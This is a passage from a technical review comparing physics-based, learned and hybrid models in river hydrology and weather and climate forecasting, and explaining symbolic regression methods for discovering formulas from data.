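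The soil-moisture results are weak evidence that SHM's named parts keep their meaning. The hybrid had no soil data in training, but NonSense did almost as well, and so did SHM with fixed parameters, at 0.86. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, which every model receives as input. The reference data also came from a weather reanalysis, which is partly model output. In earlier work, a simple readout trained on an LSTM's internal memory reached 0.90, though unlike the hybrid it needed soil data.

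Conserving water hurt some predictions. The SHM hybrid had a negative NSE in 44 catchments and the LSTM in three. Most of the 44 were also among the worst for SHM alone, which suggests faulty rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can learn to correct for a rain gauge that reads too low, but a model that conserves water cannot add the missing water. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* also found that enforcing the water balance appears to reduce accuracy. Xia argues that the constraint explains only a small part of the gap between bucket models and LSTMs, citing a water-conserving LSTM that came within 0.02 of the ordinary one.

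### Measuring how much the network compensates

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, looked for a way to detect compensation when the flow predictions are good. They first generated artificial river flow from a single bucket with the outflow law $Q = S^{1.2}/24$. When they gave a hybrid this law with unknown parameters, the LSTM recovered the true values and held them almost constant. When they gave it a linear law, $Q = S/k$, the predictions were still nearly perfect, but $k$ rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones. This happened because the linear law gives the right flow if $k = 24/S^{0.2}$, which is about 15 days when the bucket holds 10 millimetres and under 10 days when it holds 100.

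A hybrid with one unnecessary parameter did better, because training drove that parameter to zero and recovered the true model. Flexibility can therefore correct a model's faults as well as hide them.

To quantify compensation, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measured the entropy of the LSTM's internal activity, which is higher when the values spread more widely over time. They reasoned that a helpful mechanism leaves the network less to do, so the hybrid's LSTM should have lower entropy than an LSTM alone. Across 671 real British catchments, the median entropy was −151 for the LSTM alone, −128 with NonSense, −113 with SHM and −111 with the single bucket. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of catchments, and the SHM hybrid in only eight catchments.

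These entropies are weaker evidence than the artificial tests because the models did not predict equally well on real catchments, and because entropy depends on the scale of the internal values. Each LSTM had 64 of these values. Roughly halving them all and doubling the weights applied to them would hardly change the network's predictions, but it would lower the entropy by $64 \ln 2$, or about 44, which is more than the difference between the LSTM alone and the SHM hybrid.

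Plots of the parameters over time are more convincing. In one catchment, the network kept the soil capacity in NonSense almost equal to the amount of water in the soil, so the soil was always nearly full and new water passed straight through. The network also held the groundwater store nearly constant, so a model with three stores in a row behaved like a single bucket with a delay. The SHM hybrid in the same catchment also left its groundwater store unused, so the labels in both models were misleading. The unused store could not be detected from the SHM hybrid's flow predictions.

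Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tested the correction design, in which an LSTM takes a bucket model's output and produces the final flow. This hybrid performed almost as well as the ordinary LSTM. Output from NonSense lowered the network's entropy in close to 80% of catchments, so low entropy doesn't prove that a model's physics is good.

### Fixed parameters and better equations

Setting parameters once per catchment, instead of letting them change daily, makes it harder for them to compensate for errors in the equations. It also makes the model much less accurate unless the equations improve. Xia showed in November 2026 that the equations can be improved. Xia's model, CaRT+, has 14 state variables and 35 parameters per catchment. A network chooses the parameters from the catchment's attributes, and the equations then compute the predictions.

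Xia began with an 11-parameter model and looked for patterns in its errors. In flat prairie catchments, for example, the model predicted too much flow, so Xia added surface hollows that must fill before water flows out of them. AI coding agents implemented and tested such changes within hours. Xia directed the search and required every change to conserve water and be consistent with the direction of flow.

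The table gives median NSE in later years for catchments used in training, followed by catchments held out entirely, which stand in for rivers without gauges. "Hybrid HBV" is a reimplementation of Feng and colleagues' model.

| Model | Britain | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBV, fixed parameters | 0.825 / 0.735 | 0.690 / 0.632 | 0.707 / 0.609 |
| Hybrid HBV, some daily parameters | 0.832 / 0.739 | 0.713 / 0.677 | 0.748 / 0.677 |
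| CaRT+, fixed parameters | 0.863 / 0.755 | 0.765 / 0.674 | 0.778 / 0.614 |
| LSTM | 0.869 / 0.723 | 0.751 / 0.719 | 0.762 / 0.692 |

The Australian result is the most impressive for gauged rivers because Xia developed the equations without Australian data, although the parameter network did train on Australian catchments. Averaging three separately trained copies of each model put the LSTM ahead by 0.010 to 0.012 on all three continents. The LSTM copies' predictions varied more, so averaging removed more of their error.

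CaRT+ was less reliable on ungauged rivers, especially in dry regions. Its median score was higher in Britain, but this is not a clear advantage because the typical difference within a catchment was close to zero. In Australia it scored 0.037 lower than both the LSTM and the hybrid HBV in the typical catchment. Xia attributes part of the problem to the parameter network. When a catchment's attributes leave its behaviour uncertain, an LSTM can predict an average of the plausible flows, but CaRT+ must use one set of parameters. Running it 32 times with slightly altered attributes and averaging the flows raised the Australian score from 0.614 to 0.708, but lowered the score on gauged rivers from 0.778 to 0.760. Xia compared different amounts of alteration on the held-out catchments themselves, so the gain may be smaller in practice. The American and Australian held-out catchments were also scattered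 at random, which is an easier test than a whole region without gauges.

The parts of a model with fixed parameters may also fail to match the physical quantities they are named after. Xia has not yet checked the model's internal stores against measurements of soil moisture or groundwater. Janssen and Yang argue that calibration can bias even an ordinary bucket model towards parameter values that make it more flexible. For example, raising the temperature below which HBV treats precipitation as snow keeps the snow equations active for longer, which gives the model more ways to fit noise.

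### Telling whether the mechanism matters

On rivers with long records, adding a neural network clearly improves a bucket model, but the hybrid has not beaten an LSTM. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found that hybrid and LSTM models also performed similarly on extreme events. The hybrid's remaining advantage is that it estimates unmeasured quantities, which is useful only if the estimates are accurate.

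The river studies provide little evidence on whether physical structure helps more when data are scarce, as the theory predicts, because they train on decades of records from hundreds of catchments. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues call the value of hybrids on small datasets an open question. Reducing the need for data matters more in robotics, where real-world trials require specialised hardware and human supervision. But Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, describe better sample efficiency only as a potential benefit.

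The most direct check on a hybrid model is to replace its mechanism with a wrong one and retrain it. If accuracy barely changes, the original mechanism was not responsible for it. Developers can also hold the mechanism's parameters constant instead of letting the network vary them. If accuracy then falls sharply, the network was supplying something the equations lacked, and plots of the parameters may show what. A parameter that follows the seasons could reflect plant growth, whereas a capacity that tracks the water in its own store suggests that the network is bypassing that store.

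Comparisons with independent measurements need the same control. A correlation of 0.86 with soil moisture is unimpressive when NonSense scores 0.85. Testing whether a model obeys physical laws is useful but does not establish what its parts mean. *HydroTuring* (2026) offers 37 tests of whether hydrological models conserve mass, energy and momentum, but a model can conserve water and still store it in the wrong place. Flow records may not contain enough information to identify the right arrangement of stores. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) fitted models made of water-conserving units to 513 catchments, with the units arranged either as traditional bucket models or as more flexible networks. The two approaches gave the same number of stores in 386 catchments, but the same full arrangement in only 173.

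## Physics-based, learned and hybrid models of weather and climate

A bucket model of a river is only loosely based on physics, which may be why a neural network can replace so much of it without losing accuracy. The equations of atmospheric motion are much better established, and forecasters have relied on them for decades. Weather and climate are therefore a better test of whether correct equations still help when there is a long record to learn from.

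### How each kind of model makes a forecast

Let $X$ be the state of the atmosphere, meaning the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point on a three-dimensional grid. A numerical weather model moves it forward in small time steps using

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = D(X) + P(X)$$

The dynamical core, $D$, solves the equations of motion for processes large enough for the grid to resolve. The parameterisations, $P$, are approximate formulas for smaller processes such as cloud formation, and they cause much of the model's misspecification. Many meteorologists consider the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) the best model of this kind. ECMWF runs it once at high resolution to produce a forecast called HRES, and also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread of the ensemble indicates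 how uncertain the forecast is.

GraphCast, a learned forecaster from Google DeepMind, has neither $D$ nor $P$. A network $N_\phi$ takes the two latest states and outputs the state six hours later:

$$X_{t+6\text{h}} = N_\phi(X_t,\, X_{t-6\text{h}})$$

The network's first layers carry data from the grid to a mesh of points covering the globe, the middle layers pass information between mesh points, and the last layers carry the result back to the grid. For a ten-day forecast, the software feeds the output back in as input 40 times. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and the recorded weather.

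NeuralGCM keeps the dynamical core and replaces only the parameterisations:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = D(X) + N_\phi(X)$$

NeuralGCM has the same hybrid design as a river model with a learned outflow term. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability* (2025) describes how its developers trained the network through the solver, on forecasts of six hours to five days. The loss therefore includes errors that build up as the network and the solver interact. Given sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, NeuralGCM can also simulate decades of climate.

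### The physics in the training data

GraphCast and NeuralGCM both learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 is itself partly the output of a physics-based model, a 2016 version of ECMWF's IFS (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). For each 12-hour window, the software combines earlier forecasts with that window's observations to estimate the full state of the atmosphere. Where there are few instruments, as over much of the ocean, the model's physics determines more of the estimate. The result is an hourly global record with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres.

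A network trained on ERA5 can still forecast better than the model that helped to make ERA5, because observations keep correcting the reconstruction, whereas errors in an ordinary forecast accumulate for days. But the network did not have to work out the state of the atmosphere from scattered weather balloon and satellite readings. Most learned forecasters also start each forecast from a state estimated by a physics-based system, although *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first models to forecast directly from observations are emerging. Measuring a learned forecaster's efficiency by its own training data and computation therefore leaves out a great deal of earlier explicit modelling.

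### Average accuracy and cost

Learned models generally forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based ones. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 2020, the learned models GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperatures over land better than the physics-based model HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). For wind, GraphCast, Fuxi and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, all beat HRES at nearly every lead time.

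Newer learned systems produce ensembles, which can be compared directly with the ensemble from the physics-based IFS. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of temperatures over land during 2022, using a score that measures how far the whole range of forecasts lies from what happened. Three days ahead, the error of DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 was 25% lower than that of the IFS ensemble, and the error of WeatherGen, an operational version of DeepMind's GenCast, was 17% lower. A simple statistical correction to the mean and spread of the IFS ensemble at each location lowered its error by 14%. Correcting the physics model's systematic errors therefore closed more than half of the gap with WeatherNext 2.

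The difference in the computing needed to run the models is larger. Alet and colleagues' model, WeatherNext Cyclones, makes a 15-day global forecast in about a minute on one of Google's AI chips. A thousand forecasts take about 17 chip-hours, or about four minutes on the 256 chips the team uses. The IFS needs a supercomputer to produce an ensemble of 50 forecasts.

Training requires additional computation, but only once. The first of the model's six training stages had 400,000 updates of 64 examples each, equivalent to about 450 passes through the 57,000 six-hourly snapshots in its ERA5 data.

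### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters used to need two kinds of model. Coarse global models were best at predicting a storm's track, because large-scale winds steer it. Predicting its intensity required detailed regional models, because intensity depends on small-scale processes near the storm's core. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that a single model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicts both well. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were on average about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its input is on a 28-kilometre grid, which DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models use. DeepMind calls it an open question why such coarse data are enough.

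One likely reason is that the training data included more than ERA5. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from expert records of nearly 5,000 storms, and it outputs a storm's maximum wind speed directly. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, ECMWF's own learned model predicted intensity less accurately than the historical average did. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second learned system that predicts the first one's errors from the forecast conditions around the storm. Lowry reports that this correction cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season.

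Lowry also reports that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted tracks in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model in the comparison. At five days, its track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts by human experts at the US National Hurricane Center. On intensity, it only matched the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. The learned forecasts can also be erratic. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, successive DeepMind forecasts moved the track back and forth much more than the official ones did, which makes evacuation decisions harder.

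### Record-breaking weather

Average scores are a poor measure of how well models predict the rarest weather, for which a learned model has the fewest examples. Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at each of 244,450 land locations. They counted anything more extreme in 2018 or 2020 as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring locations.

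Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, as well as operational versions of the first two, against the physics-based model HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their size. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if there were a soft limit on what they could predict. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records they hardly changed. The paper concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, whereas physical laws continue to hold beyond the historical range.

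The steady growth in errors is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Let $x$ be how far a temperature turns out to be above normal, and suppose that an ideal forecast of the average explains a share $R$ of the variation in $x$. If the variation follows a bell curve, then on days when the temperature reaches $x$, the forecast will on average have been

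$$Rx$$

which is too low by $(1-R)x$. With $R = 0.9$, the ideal forecast is 1 degree too low on days 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees too low on days 15 degrees above. The error grows in proportion to the extreme even though nothing prevents the model from predicting higher values. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, make this objection, and so do Wessel and colleagues.

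This does not explain why HRES did better. A single run picked from an ideal ensemble would be too low by the same average amount as the ensemble mean, because its random departure from that mean is unrelated to what actually happens. The choice of reference data seems to be part of the explanation. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice and compared the learned models with ERA5, but HRES with ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues used the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of ERA5's heat and cold records, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when the operational estimate was the reference. HRES predicted the strength of record winds more accurately than the learned models with either reference.

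*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated all the forecasts in the same way before scoring them, and GraphCast then generally beat HRES on monthly records. In Zhang and colleagues' own checks, HRES had stayed ahead when they used the operational estimate for every model, and when they looked only at cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record.

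### Learned ensembles on records

Zhang and colleagues did not test the newer learned ensemble models, but they expected these to have similar problems because they train on the same data. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the study, called the tested models an "older generation" in Tandon's news report *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026).

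Two replies in October 2026 tested the newer systems. The table below gives Wessel and colleagues' results for heat records in 2022. The first column shows how accurately each system forecast the probability of a record.

| Forecast | Improvement over the IFS ensemble, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| IFS ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
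| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

These figures use ECMWF's operational estimate as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, the IFS gave better record probabilities than the learned systems at some lead times. The two references differ on which records occurred. ERA5 had 622,799 records in 2022 and the operational estimate had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, WeatherNext 2's record probabilities were 10% better than those of the IFS at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. Both systems missed many station records, with 50–52% above every learned forecast and 62–63% above every IFS forecast.

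Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble. For heat and cold records, all four scored better than the IFS at lead times of two to ten days when ERA5 was the reference, although their advantage shrank at longer lead times. For wind records, three scored better and the smallest, GenCast-mini, scored clearly worse. These scores cover every day, including days without a record, so avoiding false alarms also improves them. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the IFS for heat records at a two-day lead time came from days when no record occurred. On days with records, its forecasts were 3% worse than the IFS's.

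The replies refute the claim that learned models in general cannot forecast records, but they provide much less evidence about forecasts far beyond previous records. Only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, and some of these may belong to the same heatwave. A local record can also resemble ordinary weather elsewhere that a global model has trained on. For example, an unprecedented summer day in London may resemble a normal one in Madrid.

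### A warmer ocean

A model used for climate projections must respond correctly to conditions absent from its training data. Researchers test this by raising the sea-surface temperature by the same amount everywhere and comparing the model's response with that of physics-based climate models. In 2024, Kochkov and colleagues found that their model, NeuralGCM, reproduced several well-established effects when they warmed the ocean by 1 or 2 degrees, but departed from physical expectations at 4 degrees.

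*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with several runs at each level of warming. The table shows each response per degree of ocean warming, averaged over 36-year simulations.

| Response per degree | Physics-based models, +4 degrees | NeuralGCM, +2 degrees | NeuralGCM, +4 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
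| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05 degrees | 0.97 degrees | 0.75 degrees |
| Global precipitation | 3.4% more | 4.2% more | 4.1% more |

When the ocean was 4 degrees warmer, the air near the surface warmed by about 3.0 degrees in NeuralGCM and 4.2 degrees in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall to NeuralGCM's lack of feedbacks from the land. The shortfall was smaller in single-year simulations, where NeuralGCM's near-surface air warmed by 0.89 degrees per degree of ocean warming.

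NeuralGCM also reproduced the stronger warming high above the tropics, but it made errors in the upper atmosphere and the winds. For each degree of warming, the southern jet stream moved 0.38 degrees of latitude towards the pole in the physics-based models, but 0.64 degrees towards the equator in NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM's tropical lower stratosphere also cooled too much. Historically, rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss cooled the stratosphere while the ocean warmed, but NeuralGCM receives neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input. Chen and colleagues think the network learned to link a warmer ocean with a colder stratosphere, which would be a correlation in ERA5 rather than a physical response.

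In conditions closer to its training data, NeuralGCM did well. When Chen and colleagues started it from 526 real storms over the North Pacific, its predicted pattern of pressure above the surface correlated above 0.8 with the observed pattern for the first four days, though by day three the simulated storms were at least 50% too large. NeuralGCM's response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, was at least as realistic as that of the average physics-based model.

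### Carbon dioxide as a shortcut

ACE2, a fully learned climate emulator with no dynamical core, shows that a model can reproduce past warming for the wrong reason. Its inputs include sea-surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and the average amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) tested how ACE2 uses these inputs. Land warmed by 0.96 degrees between 1981 and 2014 in the ERA5 reanalysis, and both NeuralGCM and ACE2 reproduce this warming. But when the researchers held carbon dioxide constant in ACE2 and let the ocean warm as observed, the land no longer warmed.

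Physics-based models, by contrast, produce 0.90 degrees of land warming when given observed ocean temperatures and all other influences. They still produce 0.60 degrees with the same ocean temperatures but with greenhouse gases and other influences fixed at pre-industrial levels. About two-thirds of the land warming in these models therefore follows from the ocean temperatures alone.

ERA5 can't separate the two causes well. Suppose land temperature $T$ depends on ocean temperature $S$ and carbon dioxide $C$ as

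$$T = aS + bC$$

If $S$ and $C$ rise together in the training data, so that $C = kS$, the data determine only the sum $a + bk$. A model with $a$ close to zero fits the past as well as the correct one. ERA5 contains tens of thousands of examples for forecasting the next few days, but roughly one of the long-term response to warming. A physics-based model gets $a$ from the equations for how air carries heat and moisture from sea to land. NeuralGCM has the same equations in its core, which Baxter and colleagues consider consistent with its realistic land warming. Chen and colleagues cite Zhang and Merlis, who also emphasised the role of the core in an earlier experiment with 2 degrees of ocean warming.

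Models without a physical core can also reproduce most of the warming trend. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) set up a common test for learned and hybrid climate models, using observed ocean temperatures. The organisers excluded carbon dioxide as an input because they worried about overfitting, according to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026). Under these rules, a new version of ACE2 warmed the land very little. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that the hybrid model NeuralGCM captured most of the trend, and so did two fully learned models, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM. The paper proposes hiding some of ACE2's inputs at random during training, so that the network cannot depend on any single one.

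Results varied much more among the learned models than among the physics-based ones. Baxter and colleagues found that land temperature trends in the AIMIP models ranged from 0.28 degrees of cooling to 1.18 degrees of warming, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 degrees of warming in the physics-based models. One learned model, cBottle, tracked a regular reversal of stratospheric winds during its training years but not afterwards. Tests of short-range accuracy would not have revealed such faults. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that a lower forecast error does not guarantee a more accurate response to changes in climate.

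### Where each approach has the advantage

Learned models have the advantage in forecasting weather a few days ahead. Training examples are plentiful, forecasters can check every prediction within days, and the models can produce a thousand forecasts in minutes. The evidence for this advantage is strongest for average conditions, temperature extremes and hurricane tracks, and weakest for extreme winds.

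Explicit physics matters most where the record is thin or ambiguous, as it is for the response to a warmer ocean. It also still provides the training data and most of the starting states. But physics-based models are an imperfect standard for judging learned and hybrid ones. Baxter and colleagues note that physics-based models overestimate the recent warming high above the tropics by almost a factor of two, and some versions of NeuralGCM come closer to ERA5 there.

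NeuralGCM links ocean warming to land warming without using carbon dioxide as a shortcut, and it can learn processes that physicists have only approximated. Its physical core protects it only partly, since its responses still went wrong with 4 degrees of warming. Separating the core from the neural network does help people look for the cause of such errors. Chen and colleagues suggest switching off the network and testing the core alone against known solutions. GraphCast and ACE2 have no physical core to isolate, and researchers found the fault in ACE2 only when they changed an input and compared the result with what physics predicts.

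## Finding formulas from data

People had already worked out the equations used in the weather and river models. Symbolic regression is a method for finding an equation when nobody has one. A program searches through formulas built from a list of permitted symbols, such as arithmetic operations, sines and logarithms, and returns one or more that fit the data. If a short formula describes the data and the search finds it, people get a model they can read, and it may need far fewer measurements than a neural network.

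### Expression trees and genetic programming

Most of these programs store a formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. The left-hand tree below represents the formula $\theta_0 x_1$, where $\theta_0$ is a constant to fit. Adding the term $x_2$ turns it into $\theta_0 x_1 + x_2$.

```
     *                     +
    / \                   / \
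  θ0   x1      →         *   x2
                        / \
                      θ0   x1
```

Genetic programming imitates evolution. The program starts with a population of random trees, measures how well each one fits the data and selects the better ones as parents. It then makes new trees by altering part of a parent or swapping branches between two parents, and repeats the whole process for many generations.

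Early versions also chose the constants at random, so a tree with the right structure could score badly because its constants were wrong. Newer programs fit each candidate's constants to the data. PySR repeatedly evolves its formulas, simplifies them and optimises their constants, with several populations running in parallel. Operon fits the constants by non-linear least squares. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 methods and found that most of the best performers fit constants in a similar way.

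Longer formulas nearly always fit the training data better, so PySR keeps a range of formulas that trade accuracy against length. To choose one of them, it can score each formula by how much it improves on the next shorter one. If formula $i$ has error $L_i$ and complexity $C_i$, the score is

$$-\frac{\ln(L_i/L_{i-1})}{C_i - C_{i-1}}$$

Adding two symbols to a formula scores 0.35 if it halves the error, but only 0.05 if it cuts the error by 10%. The score is a rule of thumb, and no theory justifies its exact trade-off between accuracy and length.

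Trees also tend to accumulate useless parts. In *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia (2025) had the program replace parts of a tree with simpler ones that gave nearly the same output. In runs that started from the same random seed, this lowered the mean squared error by a median of 20%.

### Choosing from a fixed list of terms

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) avoids searching through trees. People first write down a library of terms, and the program looks for an equation that uses only a few of them. For a falling object with height $h$ and velocity $v$, it starts from

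$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \xi_1 + \xi_2 h + \xi_3 v + \xi_4 h^2 + \xi_5 hv + \xi_6 v^2 + \dots$$

The program fits all the coefficients by least squares, sets the small ones to zero, refits the rest and repeats until the set of nonzero coefficients stops changing. de Silva and colleagues used this method on the bridge drops.

In sparse regression, each fit is fast because the equation is linear in its coefficients, but the method cannot find a term that is missing from its library of candidates. *Discovering Multiscale Deep Formulas in Complex Systems via Neural-Guided Lambda Calculus* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the method's main limitation. The library also grows quickly with the number of variables, from 10 polynomial terms up to the third degree for two variables to 11,480 for 39. An unknown constant inside a function, such as $\omega$ in $\sin(\omega x)$, does not fit the linear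 form, so people have to guess its value or list many candidates.

### Description length

PySR's score and SINDy's cut-off for small coefficients are both heuristic. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, argue for working out how probable each formula is. Let $p(m)$ be the probability of formula $m$ before any data arrive. After data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(m \mid D) \;\propto\; p(m)\int p(D \mid m,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid m)\,d\theta$$

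The integral averages the fit over all possible values of the formula's constants $\theta$. The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is the description length $\mathcal{H}(m)$, the least information needed to write down the formula and the data together. The most probable formula therefore has the shortest description.

The integral rarely has an exact solution, but there is a good approximation. With $N$ measurements, only constants close to the best-fitting values make the data at all likely, and this region shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in each direction. The integral is thus roughly the likelihood at the best fit, $\hat L$, times $N^{-1/2}$ for each fitted quantity. A formula with $k$ constants has $k+1$ fitted quantities, because the noise level is also unknown. Taking logarithms gives

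$$\mathcal{H}(m) \approx -\ln \hat L + \frac{k+1}{2}\ln N - \ln p(m) = \frac{B(m)}{2} - \ln p(m)$$

where $B(m)$ is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. If the noise follows a bell curve and the formula's mean squared error on the data is $s^2$, this becomes

$$\mathcal{H}(m) \approx \frac{N}{2}\left[\ln(2\pi s^2) + 1\right] + \frac{k+1}{2}\ln N - \ln p(m)$$

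A better fit reduces the first term, but every added constant increases the second, and added operations usually increase the third. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) used a prior $p(m)$ that matches how often each operation occurs in a collection of existing equations. The most probable formulas under this prior, such as a constant, have no operations.

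The table shows scores for the two trees above and a longer formula. The scores are based on 100 measurements, made-up errors, and a prior that gives a penalty of 3 units for each operation.

| Formula | Mean squared error | Fit | Constants | Prior | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0 x_1$ | 1.50 | 162.2 | 4.6 | 3 | 169.8 |
| $\theta_0 x_1 + x_2$ | 0.50 | 107.2 | 4.6 | 6 | 117.8 |
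| $\theta_0 x_1 + x_2 + \theta_1 \sin x_1$ | 0.48 | 105.2 | 6.9 | 15 | 127.1 |

Adding $x_2$ is clearly worthwhile. The sine term lowers the error by 4%, which saves 2 units but adds more than 11. With 1,000 measurements, the same 4% reduction would save about 20 units and add about 12, so the longer formula would be better.

The Bayesian machine scientist, a program that Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and co-workers developed, samples formulas using this score. At each step it proposes a change to the tree. In the simplest version of the rule, it accepts every change that shortens the description, and accepts a change that lengthens it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta}$. Starting from the second formula in the table, it would accept the sine term about once in every 10,000 times that term was proposed. Accepting some changes that lengthen the description helps the search move on from formulas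 that no single change would shorten. Over a long enough run, each formula appears in proportion to its probability, but nobody can be sure that a particular run has been long enough.

Bayesian symbolic regression produces many plausible formulas, which is useful when no single one is clearly right. For example, *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible cause of a variable by the fraction of sampled formulas that contain it. The paper reports that this is competitive with specialised methods for finding causes, and often better.

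### When data can identify the formula

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues asked when a program can recover the formula that generated a dataset. They drew two formulas, each with two inputs, from the prior. They then generated 25 to 400 data points from each formula and added varying amounts of noise. They compared the Bayesian machine scientist with a neural network that had four hidden layers of ten units, and kept the best of the network's three training runs.

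At low noise, the program found the true formula, and its errors on new data were as small as the noise allowed. The network's errors stopped falling once the noise dropped below a certain level. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did even worse. At high noise, all the methods predicted about equally well.

To see why, let $s$ be the noise and $e$ the model's own error. The typical error on a new noisy measurement is then

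$$\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$$

A network has to interpolate between data points, so its own error $e$ stays above zero even when the measurements are perfect. If $e = 0.1$ and the noise $s = 0.01$, the total error is about ten times the noise. With the correct formula, only the constants remain to be estimated, and their error shrinks with the noise. But if $s = 10$ and $e = 1$, the total error is 10.05, and even a perfect model would reduce it by only 0.5%.

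More noise also makes the formula itself harder to identify. Compare the true formula, which has $k$ constants, with the simplest alternative, a single constant. Let $\delta^2$ be the variance of the true formula's output, and $\Delta_M$ the extra amount that the prior charges for it. The two descriptions are equally long when

$$\frac{N}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2}{s^2}\right) = \Delta_M + \frac{k-1}{2}\ln N$$

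For large $N$, this puts the threshold at a noise level of about

$$s_\times \approx \sqrt{\frac{\delta^2 N}{2\Delta_M + (k-1)\ln N}}$$

Above the noise threshold, a constant is a more probable explanation of the data than the true formula, so no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. For a formula with three constants and a $\Delta_M$ of 10, the exact equation gives a threshold of 0.7 times the formula's own variation with 25 points, 1.7 times with 100 and 3.5 times with 400. These are upper limits, since some other wrong formula may become more probable than the true one at a lower noise level. In the experiments with 100 points, the true formula ranked below a wrong one on some datasets starting at a noise level of about 0.6, and on nearly all of them above 2. Knowledge from outside the data could raise the threshold by making the true formula more probable before the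 data are considered.

Near the threshold, the program's predictions also had more error than the noise alone would cause, because many wrong formulas fit the data about as well as the right one. Well above the threshold, the program returned a short, readable formula that predicted about as well as possible but was not the law that generated the data.

The test gave the program an advantage over the network, because the data came from short formulas that were plausible under the program's prior.

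### Travel between American towns

Real data may not come from a short formula at all. In 2025, Cabanas-Tirapu, Danús and colleagues, in *Human mobility is well described by closed-form gravity-like models*, used the Bayesian machine scientist to predict how many people travel between towns, based on mobile-phone records from six American states. The traditional gravity model estimates the flow from an origin with population $m_o$ to a destination with population $m_d$ at distance $d$ as

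$$T = C\,\frac{m_o m_d}{d^{\alpha}}$$

The program received only the two populations and the distance for 1,000 flows in each state. It had to find one formula for all six states but could fit different constants in each. Its main competitor, a neural network called Deep Gravity, used 39 inputs, including measures of shops, schools and roads, and needed more training data.

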